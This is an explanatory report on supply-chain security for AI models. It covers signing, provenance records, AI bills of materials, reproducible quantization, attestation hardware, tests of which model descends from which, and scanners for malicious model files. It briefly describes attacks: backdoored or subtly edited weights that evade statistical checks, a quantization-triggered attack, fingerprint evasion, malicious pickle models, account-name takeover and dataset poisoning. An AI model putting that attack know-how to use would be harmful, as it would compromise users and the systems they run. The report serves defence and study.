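*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) calls SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) a strong source for how a file was produced, but warns against treating it, or any of the other formats, as proof that a system is safe. The AI profile of SPDX has fields for details such as training settings, limitations and energy use. Its Dataset profile covers how the data was collected, its known biases and whether it includes sensitive personal information.

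The formats nest because an in-toto statement can hold any kind of claim. OMS signatures and SLSA provenance both use in-toto statements, with different contents, and a developer can also put a whole CycloneDX or SPDX document inside one.

SLSA provenance and a bill of materials can both name the base model and the datasets, but SLSA provenance describes an event, while a bill of materials is an inventory. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that even a bill of materials that names an AI model does not record the process that produced a change. In the example, the details of job 4412 belong in SLSA provenance, and the license of forum-qa belongs in the bill of materials. *Minimum Elements: Data Field Requirements for AI SBOM*, a proposal for a tool that checks bills of materials, lists the model in CycloneDX as a component of type "machine-learning-model" and each dataset as a component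 of type "data".

Google argued in a 2023 post that SLSA needed no special extensions for machine learning, since training is just another build. But it acknowledged that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models, and a search for a poisoned dataset depends on that information. Google also recommended the existing SLSA build platforms, such as GitHub Actions, only for training that doesn't need GPUs or similar chips, which excludes nearly every language model.

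### Whether the model signature should cover the other records

A model can gain signed records long after its release. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, Ralph Bean follows a model from its developer to a company that uses it. Bean is a Red Hat engineer who has contributed several proposals to the OMS software.

1. The developer signs the model and adds SLSA provenance and an SPDX bill of materials.
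2. Hugging Face adds its own signature to the files it received, a feature that the OMS project hopes to persuade it to offer.
3. The company's security team checks all these records and signs a statement that it has done so.
4. The quality team adds its test results.
5. The company's server confirms that both teams have signed before it runs the model.

If the developer's signature covered the other records, removing one would invalidate the signature. But if the records are kept in one growing file, adding a test result would invalidate it too. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, Bean therefore proposes signing each record separately. OMS would neither hash the other records nor take over their contents, and a company could refuse any model that lacks a record it requires. This is probably the better design, because most of a model's history comes after its developer has signed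 it. But users who don't require a record won't notice if it is missing.

The maintainers have not settled the matter. Sigstore plans to put model card information inside the signed statement, according to the software's package page, and CoSAI lists room for such additions as an advantage of OMS. In December 2025, Bean's *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* proposed leaving the other records out by default. The proposal was still a draft in April 2026, on hold until Maruseac suggested a more general rule for excluding files.

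Another undecided question is whether the records should be separate files or lines in a single file. Bean prefers a single file and wrote the code for adding records to it in a proposal titled *Implement append functionality for claims.jsonl attestations*, but closed that proposal in April 2026 and moved the work into another one.

### The IETF draft on a model's life cycle

The Internet-Draft that Liu and Tsai discuss would join all the records in one chain. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, describes five signed records:

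1. A training data record, with one hash that stands for every document in the collection, and statements about licenses and checks for poisoning.
2. A record of the weights.
3. An optional record for a quantized copy, with the hashes of both versions, the tool and the rounding error in each layer.
4. A deployment record, which ties the model to a server and a signing key.
5. A signature on each answer the model produces, made with that key.

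Each record contains the hash of the one before, so an auditor could start from a single answer and work back to the training data. This goes much further than OMS or SLSA, neither of which covers a model's answers. Sharif also criticizes CycloneDX and SPDX for providing no cryptographic verification. That is misleading, because a developer can sign a document in either format by putting it in an in-toto statement.

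The chain is weakest at its start, because a developer could sign a record of one collection of documents and train on another. The hashes show only that the records belong together. In the draft's sample record, the developer states that all the documents are licensed and that a check for poisoning flagged none of them. An auditor would have to trust the developer on both points.

Sharif, of the London company CyberSecAI Ltd, is the draft's only author. The draft is labelled "Standards Track" because Sharif hopes it will become a standard, and the label does not mean the IETF has endorsed it. The first version is dated 31 March 2026 and was due to expire on 2 October 2026, since Internet-Drafts last six months at most unless someone updates them. Under IETF rules, people should cite it only as "work in progress".

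### What publishers document in practice

The search in the example works only if publishers name their datasets, and most don't. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an OWASP tool on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool collects whatever each model's repository discloses and turns it into a CycloneDX ML-BOM.

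| Information | Share of the 97,940 ML-BOMs |
|---|---|
| License | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

A search for a withdrawn dataset would therefore return "unknown" for about three in five of these models. The share with incomplete records is probably higher, since a publisher who names one dataset may have used others.

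The tool also scores each ML-BOM for completeness. The average was 54 out of 100, but this number is less informative because more than a third of it comes from basic fields, such as the format's name and a serial number, that were present in every file. On the other hand, the tool found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 models. This must be a limitation of the tool, because *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found intended use to be a recurring topic in a sample of 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% of those cards covered the model's architecture, test results and computing needs, but several other important topics appeared in fewer than half.

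Some of the information missing from model cards appears in technical papers. *ES-Trace* (2026) compared the cards and papers for 26 models that write code. Documentation standards for model and dataset cards covered 14 of its 20 topics, but the papers gave the fullest information on ten of those 14. For example, none of the 26 cards used Hugging Face's field for carbon emissions, although some papers reported emissions figures. Better tools could move such facts into an ML-BOM, but they can't recover information that developers never published.

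None of these studies counts how many developers issue their own signed ML-BOMs. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe adoption of the standards as limited and blame immature tools and the manual work of keeping records up to date. They also cite a survey in which only about half of the respondents knew what a software bill of materials was. There may be more activity out of public view, as Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, know of more than one major contractor that claims to produce bills of materials for AI internally.

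### Signed records that are false

A developer can leave out an embarrassing dataset and sign the rest, and the record will pass every check. CoSAI's penalty for false claims is a loss of credibility, which works well for claims about a file's hash, because any user can test them, but badly for claims about training data, because outsiders usually can't see the data and can't reliably infer it from the weights.

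The usual remedy is to have someone other than the developer write the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues at Ghent University built a training platform, AIBoMGen, that does this. A developer uploads a dataset, a base model and the training settings. The platform trains the model in a closed environment, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto record and a CycloneDX ML-BOM. In their tests, the platform detected all unauthorized changes to the files and added almost no training time.

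Developers can't run their own code on the platform, however, because they might use it to interfere with the record. The platform accepts only training procedures that its operators have approved. At present these cover only classification and regression tasks on images and tables, which rules out a model like helpdesk-7b. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the platform a proof of concept and don't intend it for production use.

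*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) relies on special hardware instead. Some processors can isolate a program even from the machine's owner and sign a statement of what ran. This would leave developers more freedom and let them keep their data confidential. But Vandendriessche and colleagues object that the approach ties users to particular chips, and that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from this kind of hardware. Atlas was developed by a team at Intel, which makes such chips, and the team tried it on only two training pipelines.

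Both approaches record which files went into training, but neither can detect whether a dataset is poisoned. That is enough for incident response, because the search for affected models starts after someone else has found the poisoned data. A company tracing its own models also has no reason to deceive itself. The case for these records is therefore strongest inside a single organization, and weaker when a customer has to rely on a supplier's account of its training data.

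### Why developers withhold training data details

Developers have legal reasons to say little about their training data. Vandendriessche and colleagues link this secrecy to a growing number of copyright disputes, and Sharif puts the damages at stake in pending lawsuits at more than $4 billion as of March 2026. A signed list of datasets would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs. Companies also regard their data as valuable intellectual property, according to Spoczynski and colleagues.

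Privacy is a better reason. A hospital can't publish the patient records it used to train a model. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends that a bill of materials refer to datasets by identifiers and cryptographic links instead of containing them. A hash of the patient records would reveal almost nothing about them. A hash would be less protection for a developer worried about copyright, because anyone could identify a public dataset by hashing it and comparing the two hashes.

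Sharif's draft partly solves this problem with a Merkle tree like the one in Sentry. Suppose a collection has four documents with hashes h1 to h4. The developer combines h1 and h2 into one hash, h12, and h3 and h4 into another, h34, then combines those two into a root hash and signs it. To prove that document 3 is in the collection, the developer hands over only h4 and h12. An auditor who has document 3 computes h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and checks that the result is the signed root. For the 15 million documents in the draft's example, a proof needs only 24 hashes.

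The auditor learns about one document and nothing about the contents of the others. But this kind of tree can't prove that a document is absent, which is what a worried customer would most want to know. It also requires the developer's cooperation.

Many developers describe their training data vaguely. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) has a category for models whose publishers give only a general description, such as "web data". That entry fills the field in an ML-BOM but doesn't show whether the model used forum-qa.

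### No agreed minimum

Governments have begun to list what a record should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 "minimum elements" for AI bills of materials in May 2026, following *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The elements fall into seven groups and cover infrastructure and security as well as models and datasets. For each model, they include its producer, hash, license and predecessors. For each dataset, they include its hash, license, sensitivity, origin and collection method. A reader could answer most of the questions in the forum-qa example from such a record.

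However, the list states that its elements "are not mandatory", even though the French cybersecurity agency welcomed them as "minimum requirements" in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). Friedman and Leiserson, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argue that an optional list can't serve as a minimum. They also find some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for software to process consistently, and fault the G7 for not basing the list on broad consultation. They would prefer a smaller set of fields that industry, researchers and open-source developers agree on in public, as happened with ordinary software.

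CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July with 17 partner agencies, covers AI software and now calls for a hash of every component, but it leaves AI-specific fields out of scope and refers readers to the G7 list in a footnote. India's cybersecurity agency has its own guidelines, which cover AI bills of materials.

The industry also hasn't chosen between CycloneDX and SPDX. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that having two partly incompatible standards confuses developers and makes it harder to exchange records. Friedman and Leiserson are less worried about this because both formats can already describe models and datasets. They worry more about the lack of agreement on which fields to fill in. Their argument is stronger, because software can translate many fields between the formats but can't fill in a dataset name that the developer left out.

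## The case for checking a model without trusting its publisher

Even if everyone agreed on which fields to fill in, users would still have to trust what the publisher wrote. Some researchers therefore want publishers to disclose enough for outsiders to repeat the work and compare the results.

The idea comes from reproducible builds. Linux distributions such as Debian compile source code into the packages that users install. If a build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source in the same environment gets the same bytes, so a tampered package will not match. After a decade of work, more than 96% of the packages in one Debian release were reproducible, according to figures that Liu and Tsai cite. Debian now lets packages into the testing stage of its next version only if they are reproducible, according to heise online's *Debian 14*.

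For AI models, quantization is the natural step to check first. Few people could afford to repeat the training of a large model, but quantization is a much smaller job and its inputs are often public. It also changes the file, so the developer's signature no longer matches.

A new signature from whoever made the quantized copy doesn't prove that the copy came from the original weights, because a dishonest publisher could tamper with the copy and still sign it validly. To test whether bartowski's copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes from Alibaba's weights, someone has to quantize those weights again and check whether the bytes match. This is called re-derivation.

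### What publishers of quantized models disclose

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and asked whether an outsider could re-derive their files. Two repositories contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For one file in each, they looked for four things:

- the full-precision weights that went into the quantizer
- the version of the quantization program, usually llama.cpp
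- the importance matrix, if the publisher used one (a file of statistics, computed by running the model on sample text, that tells the quantizer which weights matter most)
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings behind the quantization program

None of the 198 had all four. The weights and any importance matrix were available for 148 (74.7%), or for 111 (56.1%) if the full-precision file must be in the repository itself. Only 19 model cards named the llama.cpp version. No file or card recorded the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic setting that mattered most.

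No file could have passed on its metadata alone, because GGUF has no field for the build environment. For 44 of the files, Liu and Tsai did not establish that the environment matters. A checker can also guess the missing settings and confirm the guess with a matching hash. By Liu and Tsai's count, a checker could re-derive at least three of the 198 files this way, and nobody has measured the rate for the rest. That no file passed is strong evidence that publishers don't disclose enough, but it doesn't show that their files are impossible to reproduce.

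### An attempt to re-derive eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried it on four of bartowski's repositories, which are better documented than most. Each includes the full-precision weights and the importance matrix, and names the llama.cpp version. They took a 4-bit file (Q4_K_M) and an 8-bit file (Q8_0) from each repository and compared their own versions with the published ones tensor by tensor. A tensor is one array of weights, and these models have several hundred.

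The information on the model card was enough to reproduce one of the eight files. The card lacked two settings. The first was the recipe, which is the precision chosen for each tensor. "Q4_K_M" is the name of a standard recipe, but bartowski's Qwen3.5 files keep some tensors at higher precision than the standard one does. This isn't on the card, but a checker can copy the actual recipe from the file's header. The second was floating-point contraction, which affects how the program rounds.

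The table shows how many tensors matched on x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs and servers, and on the Arm processor of an Apple computer.

| File | x86, card only | x86, both settings supplied | Arm, both settings supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All | 334 of 335 |
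| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | All | All | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 | 141 of 339 | 141 of 339 |

Seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86, and five did on Arm. On x86, the Qwen3.5 files needed only the recipe, because contraction was already off by default. The two near misses on Arm are harmless, because the two processors use different codes for blocks of zeros. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B file is a real failure. It was made with an older version of llama.cpp, which compiles differently depending on the machine, and none of the six builds that Liu and Tsai tried matched bartowski's.

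Further tests showed the same pattern. They reproduced all 23 quantized versions of the smallest Qwen3.5 model with the recipe and none without it. The recipe also fixed a 4-bit copy of an IBM Granite model. For a smaller Qwen2.5 model, they reproduced bartowski's full-precision file from Alibaba's original, so users don't need to trust bartowski for that step. But all these files come from a single publisher, and most other publishers disclose less.

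The publisher has to release the importance matrix because a checker can't rely on recomputing it. Liu and Tsai recomputed one using the same sample text and llama.cpp version, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.006%, but it changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized model.

### Why rounding changes the file

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they round as they calculate. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. Many processors can also do both operations in one step and round only at the end, which gives 0.0088. Combining the operations this way is called floating-point contraction, and the compiler determines whether a program uses it.

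Both answers are legitimate, but they can make a quantizer produce different files. For each block of weights, the quantizer tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost tied, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one it keeps, and a new scale can change the stored codes. For example, the weight of 0.137 is stored as 7 with a scale of 0.02 but as 6 with a scale of 0.0211.

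Liu and Tsai quantized one model on an Arm machine and an x86 machine with the default settings, and the files differed in three of the four formats they tested. Each machine produced the same file every time it ran the job. With floating-point contraction turned off, the two machines produced identical files in all four formats.

The loss of quality was negligible. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. Liu and Tsai tested only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in one format. Still, the fix is a single compiler setting, and there is no evident reason not to adopt it. A proposal to make it the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

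A checker who instead accepts small differences and flags only large ones leaves too much room for tampering. Someone who doesn't know the build environment would have to tolerate changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, which in a 1.5-billion-parameter model allows about two million small edits. Some attacks need far fewer. Liu and Tsai got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by making tiny changes to the weights for a single word, and none of their statistical checks detected the changes.

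Checking random parts of a model file doesn't save much work. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 blocks were altered, a checker would have to re-derive about 800,000 blocks from the original weights to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block, and would normally need to download all the original weights first.

### What re-derivation cannot catch

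Re-derivation protects users from a dishonest middleman but not from a dishonest developer. If the original weights contain a backdoor (hidden behavior that a particular input sets off), an honest quantized copy may contain it too, and the hashes will match. Liu and Tsai also cite an attack called Mind the Gap, in which the attacker prepares a full-precision model that behaves well until someone quantizes it, even if the quantization is honest. A publisher could also choose a harmful importance matrix. A checker would know which matrix the publisher used, but not whether it was a good one.

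The study covers llama.cpp, which quantizes on ordinary processors, and models of up to 14 billion parameters. Other common formats, such as GPTQ and AWQ, come from programs that run on GPUs, and Liu and Tsai suspect that some of these programs may never give repeatable results. Users would need another kind of evidence for files made by those programs.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

One option is the kind of hardware Atlas uses, which isolates a program and signs a statement of what ran. This hardware now includes GPUs, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. The processor signs a report on the isolated virtual machine, the GPU supplies a report on itself, and the link between the two is encrypted. Together the reports show that particular software started on genuine hardware, but they don't by themselves identify any model.

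Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, add the missing link. To quantize a model, their system works as follows:

1. It loads the original model, the tokenizer and the settings into sealed memory and hashes them.
2. It quantizes the model on a sealed GPU.
3. It hashes the result.
4. The processor signs a report containing these hashes, the identity of the software and the GPU's own report.

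A user can then check that the first hash belongs to the developer's release and that the last one matches the downloaded file. Nobody has to repeat the quantization, so differences in rounding don't matter. The method also works for GPU formats, and the test used AWQ.

Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B took 813 seconds instead of 774, which the team reports as a 4.8% overhead. The overhead for fine-tuning three models was at most 2.3%. Both comparisons use an already sealed machine as the baseline, so they exclude the overhead of sealing it.

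Training needs an extra step, because programs usually read their data from disk in random order, and an ordinary hash depends on the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record together with its position in the dataset and multiply the results. The product is the same in any order, but it changes if someone swaps or alters a record. Training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took 5.6% longer with this method. The team has not yet extended it to training across many machines, which is how developers make large models.

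Two other proposals use sealed hardware for only part of the work. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that many machines can seal only the processor, not the GPU, so full-scale training inside the sealed part is often impractical. Its design keeps the model in the sealed processor, sends the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU, and recomputes some of the results to check them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model at full speed on ordinary chips while recording cryptographic evidence, then repeating selected steps in sealed hardware. Both save a lot of time, but a checker who samples at random will probably miss cheating confined to a few steps, for the same reason as with blocks of weights.

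All these methods require trust in the chip makers and in whoever has the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to the hardware and less than $1,000 of equipment can forge attestations. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope because they assume that data centers guard their machines. That assumption doesn't hold when a publisher quantizes models at home, because the person the user is trying not to trust controls the machine. Attestation is more convincing if the publisher rents the machine from a cloud company, although the user then has to trust that company.

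### Tests of whether one model descends from another

Statistical tests can work on models that are already public, often without the publisher's help. Fine-tuning and quantization usually change weights only slightly, while two models trained separately have almost unrelated weights, even if they share an architecture. The tool in *modelDNA* uses this difference, and reads a 100–300 MB sample of a 7-billion-parameter model in about two minutes instead of downloading about 15 GB. On a scale where 1 means identical direction and 0 means unrelated, a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

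Most such tests show that two models are related but not which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a third model from the same family. Suppose each model is a point on a map, with the parent at (0, 0) and two fine-tuned children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the parent to its children are 90 degrees apart, while the directions from either child to the other two models are only 45 degrees apart. So the model with the widest angle between the directions to the other two is probably the parent. Real models have billions of dimensions instead of two, but the calculation is the same.

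*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether a model descends from a particular training run. Models remember recent training data better than older data. If the developer shuffled the data before training, an unrelated model should predict the later examples no better than the earlier ones, so a model that does predict them better almost certainly descends from that run. The tester does not need the suspect model's weights but must know the order of the training data, which few developers publish.

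| Test | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *modelDNA* | Weights of both models | Found the parent of all 13 derived models; no false matches in 107 comparisons |
| Earlier test of outputs, rerun by Li and colleagues | Answers from both models | Missed 14 of 160 related pairs; 1 false match in 2,400 |
| Witness Overlap, by Li and colleagues | Weights of both models and a third relative | Told parent from child in 95.3% of decisions |
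| Training-order test, by Kuditipudi and colleagues | Original training order; probabilities from the suspect model | Odds of a chance result at most about 1 in 100 million, for all but six of over 40 fine-tuned models |

These results are good, with some caveats. Finding no false matches in 107 comparisons is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%, which would produce many false accusations on a hub with millions of models. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from the family relationships that publishers declare on Hugging Face, so they partly relied on the kind of claim these tests are meant to check. The correct answers also depend on what counts as related. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) found in *Who Built This Model?* that earlier weight-based tests recognize models with a shared base but often confuse different-sized models from one series with unrelated ones.

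Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can train the model to evade detection. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a test against an attacker who does this with full knowledge of the detection method. For one 7-billion-parameter model, training harder for evasion eventually made the origin only slightly harder to detect and made the model much worse. That result is encouraging, but *modelDNA* acknowledges that published attacks have defeated fingerprints once thought robust. No test based on weights can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers.

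These tests are most useful when someone lies about a model's origin or leaves it out. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's, and no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis, so a public tool would have helped. But a copy of Qwen with a few malicious edits is still descended from Qwen, so proving descent doesn't prove that the copy is faithful. *modelDNA* also can't reliably distinguish a 4-bit copy from a lightly fine-tuned model. Only re-derivation or attestation can show that the copy is what it should be.

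### What a standard would have to require

Quantized models mainly need a fuller signed record. Liu and Tsai want whoever quantizes a model to sign a manifest with the hash of the original weights, the full recipe, the hash of the importance matrix, the build environment, and the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata. They found no current specification that requires both the matrix and a usable description of the environment. The IETF draft, which its author renewed in August 2026, calls for a hash of the quantization tool, but someone with a different computer can't use that hash to work out how to build an equivalent tool. SLSA provenance already has general fields that could hold this information, so no new format is needed. A standard would only have to make those fields compulsory and define their contents.

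In Liu and Tsai's plan, independent rebuilders do the checking. They repeat the quantization and enter their signed results in a transparency log, where users can look them up. When every honest build gives the same bytes, one honest rebuilder can expose a mismatch. The free tool ggufpacker already checks files across machines in this way, but only files made with it.

Publishers would have little of the work to do if llama.cpp recorded its version and build settings automatically. They would still have to release their full-precision weights and importance matrices, and at least one of these was missing for 50 of the 198 repositories. Rebuilders would have more to do, because they would have to download about 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model and repeat the job for every quantized version. Bartowski offers 23 such versions of one small model. Liu and Tsai don't say who would pay for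 this.

Hugging Face seems the obvious candidate to run the checks, much as Debian checks packages before it accepts them. It already stores many of the files and could show the result on each model's page. Users would then depend on Hugging Face again, but anyone who doubted a result could repeat the check, which they can't do with a "signed" badge. Developers could also reduce the need for rebuilders by quantizing their own models and signing the copies. That would take less work for the most popular models, but it would not help with the many fine-tuned models and unusual formats that independent publishers supply, and users still could not check the developer's own work.

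## Which attacks signatures and provenance records would stop

Signatures, provenance records and re-derivation help users check whether a model is what its publisher says it is. Many attackers don't need to lie about that, and safe file formats and scanning may do more against them. A fair comparison therefore has to cover all five defences for each attack. The comparison here assumes that users check signatures and know which signer to expect, which is generous because nobody has shown that many do.

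### Files altered after release

Model signing exists mainly to stop this attack, but well-documented cases are hard to find. The attack is certainly possible, since intruders do get into hubs, as they did at Hugging Face in 2026. An attacker may not even need access to the hub. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that an attacker could tamper with a mirror site or a computer's cached copy. Users would then load the altered model while the original on the hub remained unchanged.

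Most of the evidence comes from controlled tests. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a small tool that records a model's hash when a developer saves it and checks the hash again before loading. The tool can also protect the record with a secret key that the producer and the user share. In eight scenarios, it caught and missed what Dhekne expected. The misses included a forgery by someone who had the shared key and an old model that came with its old, valid record.

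A public-key signature such as OMS prevents forgery but does not stop an attacker from replacing a model with an older version, so Kliukovkin wants operators to specify the version as well as the signer.

A signed provenance record would stop the same attacks as a signature if it included the hashes of the finished files. Quantizing the original model again and comparing the results can expose an altered quantized copy. Safe formats and scanners help only if the attacker adds code, so they would not have stopped the PoisonGPT demonstration, which edited the weights.

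### A malicious model from its own author

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs during six weeks of spring 2026. Their tool, ModelShield, runs each model on an isolated machine and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening files or connecting to other computers. It then compares the sequence of requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. By 19 August it had found 105 more in a further 224,164 models.

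One of the 41 posed as a Qwen2 model. It should have had about 300 MB of weights, but the file was 10.2 kB, and loading it gave a remote attacker control of the computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a similar tool, which found 23 malicious files among 77,974 on Hugging Face, or about 1 in 3,400. Ali and Case's first scan found 1 in 2,600. The two rates agree reasonably well, given that the samples differ and that the tool with the lower rate monitored models only while they loaded.

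Both rates probably overstate how common real attacks are. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 models as real-world malware. In the older *PickleBall* collection of 84 malicious models, 16 only print a message, and many such files are probably demonstrations.

Neither signatures nor provenance records would have exposed these authors, because they could have signed with their own logins and authors write their own provenance records. Re-derivation could show that a supposed copy of Qwen doesn't come from Qwen, but only if the author names a specific original model and a conversion method.

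A user who accepted only safetensors and GGUF files would have avoided all 41 models, because each used pickle or a format that can contain it.

That user would also have to refuse any Python code that comes with a model. Siddiq and colleagues searched five hubs and found such code in about 45,000 repositories, including 36,697 (1.74%) of those on Hugging Face. The code usually runs only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. Among 612 online discussions and code proposals, they found some developers who mistakenly believed that the setting only lets the program read a model's description.

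A search of the code for known signs of malware found mostly harmless matches, the most common being a pattern for a 3D graphics format. So there is little evidence that attackers often use this route, but a safe format for the weights does not close it.

### How much scanners catch

Most scanners read a model file without running it and look for functions that an attacker might use. Ali and Case tested four scanners on their 41 malicious models and on 252 harmless ones from the *PickleBall* collection.

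| Scanner | Malicious models caught, of 41 | False alarms, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 91 |

These figures depend heavily on the setup. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* reports 96 false alarms for a different version of Fickling on almost the same harmless models.

ModelShield can't be judged on the 41, because it found them. In a fairer test, Ali and Case ran the four scanners on 10,000 models and checked every model that any of them flagged. Eight of the 565 flagged models were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of those eight. Together, the scanners produced about 70 false alarms for each malicious model they found.

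Hugging Face's own warnings also flag harmless files. In their sample of popular new repositories, Qin and colleagues found 21 files labeled "unsafe", all of them harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, and used an ordinary Python function that attackers also use. Another 2,998 files were labeled "caution". Users who see this many warnings will probably learn to ignore them.

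Scanners also miss files they can't open. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners, and none could read seven malicious files with unusual packaging. The fake Qwen2 model used a similar trick.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones. It then uses a language model to judge whether the suspicious steps look like a normal part of loading a model. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. That is a large improvement, but the test files included attacks that the team had designed DITTO to catch, and an attacker may find ways to mislead the language model.

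Running the model, as ModelShield does, detects most disguised malicious code but misses code that waits for a certain date, input or operating system. Speed is less of a problem. One copy of ModelShield can check about 4,900 models a day, not counting download time, so 100 copies could check all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face in about six days if each repository held one model of ordinary size.

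### A re-registered account name

When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, somebody else may be able to register the name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could exploit this. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services for running models in the cloud, still offered models from publishers whose accounts no longer existed. The team registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing its own code under the old model names, and gained access to the machines the services ran them on. Google then began checking daily for models whose publishers' accounts had disappeared.

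A user who had recorded the original signer could detect the change of owner from the signature, because the new owner of the name has a different login. This check would fail if the original signer used an email address at a domain that has since lapsed, because an attacker could buy the domain too. A hub that signs on behalf of its users, as in the Kaggle prototype, would have to tie signatures to a permanent account number so that the new owner of a name doesn't inherit the old owner's identity.

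A simpler defence is to specify the exact version of a model by its hash, so that the program stops if that version is gone. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) notes that Hugging Face recommends this but doesn't enforce it. The defence protects existing users, but not someone who comes across the name for the first time.

### A compromised publisher or build tool

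The clearest case is an attack on software rather than on a model. In December 2024, attackers got into the system that automatically builds the Python package for YOLO and released versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. Nguyen and colleagues note that the attackers changed the package's code for downloading and loading models.

PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, published an analysis of the attack that month. The first two malicious versions came out of the project's real build system, so they had valid provenance attestations. The attackers released two more with an old access token, and these had no attestations. A rule that every version must have an attestation would have blocked only the second pair. The provenance records did help investigators work out how the attackers had got in.

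Rebuilding the package from the public source code would have worked better. That code didn't contain the mining program, so the rebuilt package would not have matched the published one.

Signatures stop attackers who can imitate a publisher but don't have its signing key. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name torchtriton, the same name as a package that PyTorch's test versions needed. Python's installer chose it over the real package on PyTorch's own server. Checking the publisher's signature would have stopped the attack, because the attacker didn't have PyTorch's keys.

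If an attacker steals only a model developer's hub password, the files the attacker uploads will lack the developer's signature. If the attacker also controls the login that the developer signs with, or the machines that train the model, the signature will be valid.

### Poisoned training data

Hashes can catch data poisoning that involves tampering with published data. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses from which users download the images. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2023 that some of the domains had expired, and that an attacker could have bought enough of them for $60 to control 0.01% of the images. If the dataset's publisher adds a hash for each image, users can reject any that have changed, though they will also lose images that a website has harmlessly resized.

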